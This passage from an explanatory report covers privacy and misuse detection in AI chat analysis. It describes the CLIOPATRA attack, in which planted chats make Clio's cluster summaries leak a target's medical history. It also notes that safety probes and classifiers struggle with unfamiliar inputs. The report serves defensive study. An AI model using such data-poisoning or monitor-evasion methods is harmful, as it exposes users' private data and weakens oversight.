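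Even summaries can reveal private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting chats designed to be grouped with a target's chat and make the group's summary expose it. They knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could extract the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The targets' chats were synthetic. Anthropic reports that outside auditors of its 2026 pilot couldn't identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors didn't consider attackers who plant chats.

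*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) formally guarantees differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published results. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's use of Urania to study prompts about images. Differential privacy suits reports on overall trends, but it will also hide a single novel request, so someone must still see individual requests to find individual harms. An operator can reduce the loss of privacy by limiting who sees these requests, deleting the originals after labelling, and removing personal details before training.

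### Evidence of use in production

It is unclear whether any major AI company uses a novelty score in production. A search found no company document describing one, but this is weak evidence that none does, because companies keep many details of their filters private and the search may have missed a mention in the long system cards released with new models.

The companies do describe other ways of finding new problems. A 2025 summary of Anthropic's safeguards lists rewards for people who report jailbreaks, outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for them, and several options for responding quickly. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using both automated classifiers and human review, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions regular updates to the classifiers based on how people use its models. OpenAI often launches with stricter policies and adjusts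 them as it learns more about the risks.

These methods depend on someone reporting an attack, noticing a pattern or writing a rule. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on monitoring Gemini, concludes that both probes and language-model classifiers still have difficulty with inputs unlike their training data.
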